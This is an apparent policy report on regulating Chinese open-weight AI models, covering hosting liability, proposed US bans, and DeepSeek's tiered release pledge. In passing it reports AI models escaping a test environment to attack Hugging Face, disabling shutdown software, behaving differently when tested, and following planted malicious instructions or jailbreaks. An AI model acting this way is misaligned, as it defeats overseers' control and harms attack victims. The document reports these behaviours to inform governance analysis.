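The AI Office may have too few staff to use its powers. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Britain has no comparable law. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including weak safeguards for irreversible releases and unclear liability when AI causes harm.

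### American tests and purchasing rules

The United States has no federal law that divides duties between a model's developer and its host. CAISI tests Chinese models and publishes the results, but it can't stop a company from hosting them.

CAISI's tests can still inform a host's decisions. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they process. With a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses come with the weights, so a host that adds no defences passes them on to every customer. CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also found weak safeguards.

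Governments can refuse to buy or use the models. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025. The defence policy law for 2026 required the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. An app ban keeps state data away from DeepSeek's servers, but it may not cover DeepSeek's weights running on Amazon's servers. A ban on the developer's models covers both. Which ban makes sense depends on whether the concern is where the data goes or how the model behaves.

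### Proposals to ban or label Chinese models

In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) reports that Kimi K3 set off a debate in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang describe a shift in Washington by July towards the ideas of banning open models by country of origin and making companies label where a model comes from.

One option was the Entity List, which mainly restricts exports to named foreign companies. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs in 2025. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios, says this would effectively block American access to their technology, but that is doubtful because Americans can still download GLM models from Z.ai, which has been on the list since January 2025.

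Sanctions would be a stronger measure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he was considering sanctions on Moonshot, according to China Money Network. Sanctions normally bar Americans from paying the sanctioned company. Large hosts could hardly keep their agreements with Moonshot without paying it, so sanctions would probably lead American cloud providers to drop K3. They would have much less effect on DeepSeek's models, which hosts can sell without any agreement, and none on private copies.

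By mid-October the government had done neither. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a narrower approach of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would also support American models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

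In November, three people told Reuters that officials were considering a rule requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. It would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

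An Airbnb guest who read such a notice would learn who trained the model but not who runs it, where the messages go or what filters apply, facts that matter more for privacy.

In a report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which spread through rural phone networks because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

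This is a good argument against relying on heavily adapted copies. It is weaker for a company that rents an unmodified model from a host, because such a company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests. Renaming also undermines a simple disclosure rule, because a company may not know what its suppliers' products contain. The committees' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", or list of the AI components in a product. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

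The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* places more responsibility on the American buyers of Chinese models than on the hosts. In it, the two chairmen write that companies adopting these models "are not simply choosing a cheaper tool". But a buyer like Airbnb is not the most likely source of a cyberattack. If American clouds had to drop Chinese models, honest customers would move to other models, and criminals could run private copies that no company monitors.

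### If a hosted model helps in an attack

The House committees report that attackers breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

In a similar hypothetical case, a criminal uses a false name to rent access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from a small American host that has no filter. An agent running on the model breaks into a clinic in Lyon, copies patients' records and shuts down the booking system for three days. Two weeks earlier, a security company had warned the host by email about that account.

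| Party | What the law or a contract could hold it to | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal | Prosecution in France or the United States | Finding them |
| The host | A negligence claim by the clinic, stronger because of the warning | No rule clearly requires a host to filter or monitor |
| The company that rents machines to the host | Little, unless it also knew | It probably could not see the requests |
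| Z.ai | EU duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, if GLM-5.3 has systemic risk | A fine goes to the EU, and the clinic gets nothing |
| The clinic | Protecting patients' data, and reporting the breach within 72 hours | It is also the victim |

The email matters most because it lets the clinic argue that the host could have closed the account that day and chose not to. Without the email, the host could say that it had no reason to suspect one customer among thousands. The host's terms of service would not protect it from this claim, since the clinic never agreed to them. The host could still argue that the criminal, not its service, caused the harm, and American courts have not settled how far that defence applies to AI. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

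The clinic's claim against Z.ai would be harder to pursue. The clinic would have to show that Z.ai should not have published the weights, or should have published a safer version, and then enforce a judgment in China. Z.ai's safety pledges might help show what a careful developer would have done, but they give the clinic no right to sue.

Updated EU product-liability rules may give patients a new way to seek compensation. EU countries must apply the rules to products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the company that imported the product. A court might one day treat a Western host as the importer of a Chinese model, but it would first have to decide that a model is defective because it helps a hacker, which would be a large step. The rules wouldn't cover GLM-5.3 as released, because Z.ai published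 it before that date.

How much evidence the police could get would depend on how the criminal accessed the model. An American host has logs and payment records that an American court can order it to hand over, and French police can request them through established channels. If the criminal had used Z.ai's own API, the logs would be in China. If the criminal had run a private copy, there might be no logs at all, and the host's row in the table would not apply.

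## Whether a voluntary pledge can restrain an open release

If a criminal attacks a clinic with a downloaded model, courts can at best make someone pay for the damage. Only the developer could have kept the model from the criminal, by not publishing it. A pledge can influence the decision to publish if five conditions hold. The developer must apply the pledge before uploading the weights, specify what result would stop the release, and test the model honestly. Withholding the model must also make a difference, which it won't if a rival publishes an equally dangerous one a week later. Finally, the developer must face consequences for breaking the pledge.

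Among Chinese pledges, DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 comes closest to meeting these conditions. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, then puts it in one of three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The "red lines" in the table are the risk levels DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

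| Tier | How the model compares on a given danger | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or ahead of the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | An analysis against the red lines, steps to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or ahead of the leading closed models | A written record showing enough margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

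DeepSeek rates each danger separately (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model that is mediocre overall can be placed in the top tier for hacking.

### Deciding before the upload

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights can consider only what testers have found by then. For example, Epoch AI reported GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox after Z.ai had published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that new abilities can be hard to predict, so even a developer that follows a strict pledge will miss some dangers.

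Developers have reason to be cautious before releasing open weights. A developer that waits a month unnecessarily loses some goodwill and some users, but it can't correct the mistake of publishing too early.

A voluntary pledge can more easily restrain an open release if the developer hasn't already promised a date. On the day it launched K3.1 Pro, Moonshot announced when it would publish the weights, so acting on any later doubt would have meant breaking a promise to its users. DeepSeek now approves its web and API service separately from the weights, and can put a model on sale without saying when, or whether, people will be able to download it. For L2 models, it must also consider a phased rollout, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*.

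### Saying what would stop the release

Nobody knows exactly how much hacking skill makes a model too dangerous to publish, so any numerical limit a developer picks will look arbitrary. DeepSeek avoids this by relying on expert judgement instead.

A pledge with a somewhat arbitrary threshold can work, as speed limits do, if everyone can tell who broke it. A developer could promise, for example, to withhold any model that completes AISI's 32-step network attack in at least half its attempts after testers have removed its refusals. Kimi K3, with its refusals in place, completed the attack once in ten attempts. Experts could check whether the developer had kept its promise even if they disagreed about whether half is the right share.

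DeepSeek says it won't release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability. But it doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of how far its most capable models are from the red lines, so outsiders won't be able to tell a model that passed easily from one that barely passed.

### Testing honestly

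Developers have an incentive to judge their own models safe. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including security, legal, product and operations, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. Some of the people who approve a release will therefore have jobs that depend on releasing models. However, DeepSeek promises to keep its safety testers organisationally separate from the teams that manage releases.

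Even sincere testers can misjudge a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

Anyone with enough hardware can repeat a developer's tests on an open-weight model after publication, which is one advantage over closed models here. Irregular, for example, tested Kimi K3 on a copy it ran itself. DeepSeek will now state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. If it falsely claimed that a model couldn't write working exploits, a security company would probably find out within weeks. That would be too late to stop the release, but it gives developers a reason not to lie if they want people to trust their next model.

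### Limits that rise with the competition

Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability sets a limit that rises whenever a rival's model improves.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a test scores hacking skill from 0 to 100, and a model that scores 70 can break into a typical hospital network without expert help. A lab trains three models in a year and considers publishing each one.

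| | Best closed model | Best open model from a rival | The lab's new model | Rule: stay below the best closed model | Rule: don't beat the best open model | Rule: stay below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 50 | 55 | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| May | 75 | 50 | 65 | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| September | 90 | 80 | 78 | Publish | Publish | Withhold |

A lab that follows the closed-model rule publishes all three models, including one that can break into hospitals. The rule's limit rose from 60 to 90 in eight months, although hospitals were no better protected. The rival's open model, at 80, also complied, so two labs can both keep their promises and still publish dangerous models. If both had promised not to exceed the best open model, neither would have published anything above 50.

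DeepSeek's policy has a related weakness. It would put the lab's January and May models in L2, which requires a red-line analysis. The September model is the most dangerous of the three, but it would be in L1 because a rival has already published a stronger one.

If a rule allows each developer to beat the best open model by three points, ten successive releases can add thirty points without any single release looking alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and compares such rules with a European transport principle under which a new system must add no more risk than the best existing ones. That principle works in transport because regulators have already accepted the existing systems as safe, whereas a competitor's latest AI model may itself be too dangerous.

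An open release can also weaken other companies' promises. METR's sample *Safety Security Framework* (2025) doesn't require a developer to protect a model's unreleased weights from theft if the model is inferior to what is already openly available.

Comparing K3 with other open models is better than comparing it with closed ones, because criminals can already run open models without anyone watching. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a comparison between K3 and closed models tested without their safeguards. Such tests overstate the help a criminal can get from closed models, though criminals do sometimes get past the safeguards.

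A literal ban on beating the best open model would stop open models from ever improving. DeepSeek's approach for L2 is more sensible because beating the best open model leads to closer scrutiny instead of an automatic ban. The final decision should then depend on a fixed limit. That limit does little good once a rival's stronger model is public, so it has to bind whichever lab reaches it first.

### What one more open model adds

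The main argument for publishing is that the marginal risk is small if people can already get the same ability cheaply elsewhere. OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss-120b support this argument. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Two open Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, did about as well.

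A marginal comparison can miss how capable open models already are. On the same test, the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. Publishing gpt-oss added little only because open models in general were already close to that level.

Open models also help defenders, who can run them on their own machines without sending sensitive code to another company. In summer 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Graylin and colleagues, defenders turned to Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 after the refusals that obstruct attackers also kept an American closed model from helping them.

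The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* suggests that closed labs' warnings about open models are a "story" that also promotes their own products. Closed labs do profit when customers distrust open models, but that doesn't make the warnings false. UK AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

The best reply to the marginal-risk argument is that two models with the same score are not equally dangerous if only one runs behind server-side safeguards, which a private copy of an open model lacks. The argument for release is therefore strong when a better open model already exists, and the benefits to defenders are then a reason to publish. It is weak when the only comparable models are closed. In that case, a closed developer could provide some of those benefits by giving vetted defenders special access, as Anthropic did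 with Mythos Preview, but it would have to vet people quickly enough to help during an attack.

### How much time the lag gives defenders

Closed models usually gain a new ability first, so defenders may have months to fix their software before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Moonshot relies on this when it says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. According to Maier, Moonshot also argues that such abilities should spread gradually.

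Hedlin (2026) cites AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for open models on hacking in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Some developers are further behind. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse on AISI's simulated network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking. Defenders have to plan for the shortest lag, since criminals can choose the best open model.

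*Moonshot's Red Queen*, written after Kimi K3's launch in July, considers how a shrinking lag between closed and open models affects restricted releases. When open models were at least six months behind, a closed lab could reasonably share a new model with selected defenders for two months before selling it to everyone. The article suggests the gap may now be closer to five months, counted from the end of the closed model's main training run. After two months of restricted access, everyone else would have at most three months with the closed model before an open one caught up. If the gap fell to two months, the restricted period would help only the selected defenders. The article adds that the greater risk might then come from keeping new abilities away from people who would use them well. A shorter lag could therefore also push closed labs to release sooner.

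There is no clear sign that the lag in hacking ability has shrunk since July. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months.

But even a long lag helps only with some attacks. It gives defenders time to find and fix old flaws in their software, but it would not have protected Firefox users from GLM-5.3's attacks on newly fixed flaws, because those users needed faster updates.

### When a rival publishes anyway

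One company's restraint can be pointless if its competitors don't share it. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open models. Suppose all seven had trained a similarly dangerous model, and each had a 90% chance of withholding it, independently of the others. The chance that all seven would hold back is

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48.

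More likely than not, at least one lab would publish. The actual chance could be higher or lower because the labs watch each other. Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3 may have encouraged Alibaba to publish Qwen3.8-Max, and if a well-known company held back, others might too.

Withholding a model matters more when few other models have its abilities. No open model is known to have broken the encryption schemes that MiniMax's internal model MIM broke, so withholding MIM delays the spread of that skill until someone else develops it.

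Under a policy like DeepSeek's, each lab's release decisions also affect the other labs. If Moonshot holds back a strong model, the best open model stays weaker, and more of DeepSeek's models fall into the tiers that need special approval. If Moonshot publishes it, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1 and needs only the usual safety assessment, even if it is also dangerous. A shared fixed limit would remove this effect, but the Alliance pledge does not set one.

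### How Western promises fared

Western developers of open models have a mixed record, and OpenAI has the best. It measured gpt-oss against a fixed danger level, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests. This is the closest precedent for MiniMax's delay of M4. OpenAI's promise was easy to keep, though, because gpt-oss was weaker than models the company already sold.

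Meta promised more, because it released the weights of its flagship Llama models. Its February 2025 framework said it would not release a model that would significantly help someone cause any of the catastrophes it listed. Meta isn't known to have withheld a model under that rule, so it is hard to say whether it would follow the rule if doing so hurt its business. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's comparison of published safety frameworks doesn't include one from the company.

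The most expensive recent examples of restraint come from closed developers. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

That conflict is sometimes milder for Chinese developers, because a company that withholds the weights of a dangerous flagship can still sell access to it. Alibaba already keeps Qwen4-Max closed, probably because it earns more that way. The conflict is worse for a startup such as Moonshot, which relies on open releases to attract users.

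### What could make a broken pledge costly

Z.ai and MiniMax are now listed in Hong Kong, where companies must disclose information likely to move their share price and can be penalized for misleading investors. Moonshot was also planning a listing, according to a report linked in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). If MiniMax told investors that M4 had passed outside tests that never took place, it would be taking a legal risk. If it published M4 despite a bad result, it would probably break no exchange rule unless the result was serious enough to affect its shares. No investor or exchange is known to have acted against a Chinese developer over a safety pledge. DeepSeek and ByteDance aren't listed, so these rules don't apply to them.

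Foreign customers have leverage over Chinese labs because, Graylin reports, they have become the labs' main source of growth. So far they have used it for purposes other than enforcing safety pledges. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices because of how the company handles data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Many customers also choose Chinese models because they can download them, so they might be more likely to punish a developer for withholding weights than for publishing them. The large cloud hosts could require safety tests in their contracts, but the terms reported so far are financial.

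According to Graylin, Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and already find those rules burdensome. A legal duty to test models before publishing them would therefore probably change their behaviour more than another pledge. The government hasn't proposed such a duty, and its draft export rules would license open releases automatically.

Outside evaluators can embarrass a developer and influence what it promises, but they have had less success in stopping releases. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps China's most capable institution for testing advanced models. But he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, and the laboratory also trains its own models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety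 group found in October that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a framework written by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Moonshot published Kimi K3 even after UK AISI and CAISI reported its weak safeguards, although it did cut hacking data from the next version.

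China has signed general statements on AI risk, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts. AI safety was also on the agenda when Xi met President Trump in September 2026, according to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). No agreement on open weights is known to have followed.

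An agreement to limit open releases would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model. The American and Chinese governments would still have to agree on a test for dangerous abilities. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety tests. Others pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted common procedures for avoiding collisions although neither trusted the other.

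Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so China would have to give up more than the United States under a pledge to restrict open releases, and it would probably want something in return. Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked for Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists.
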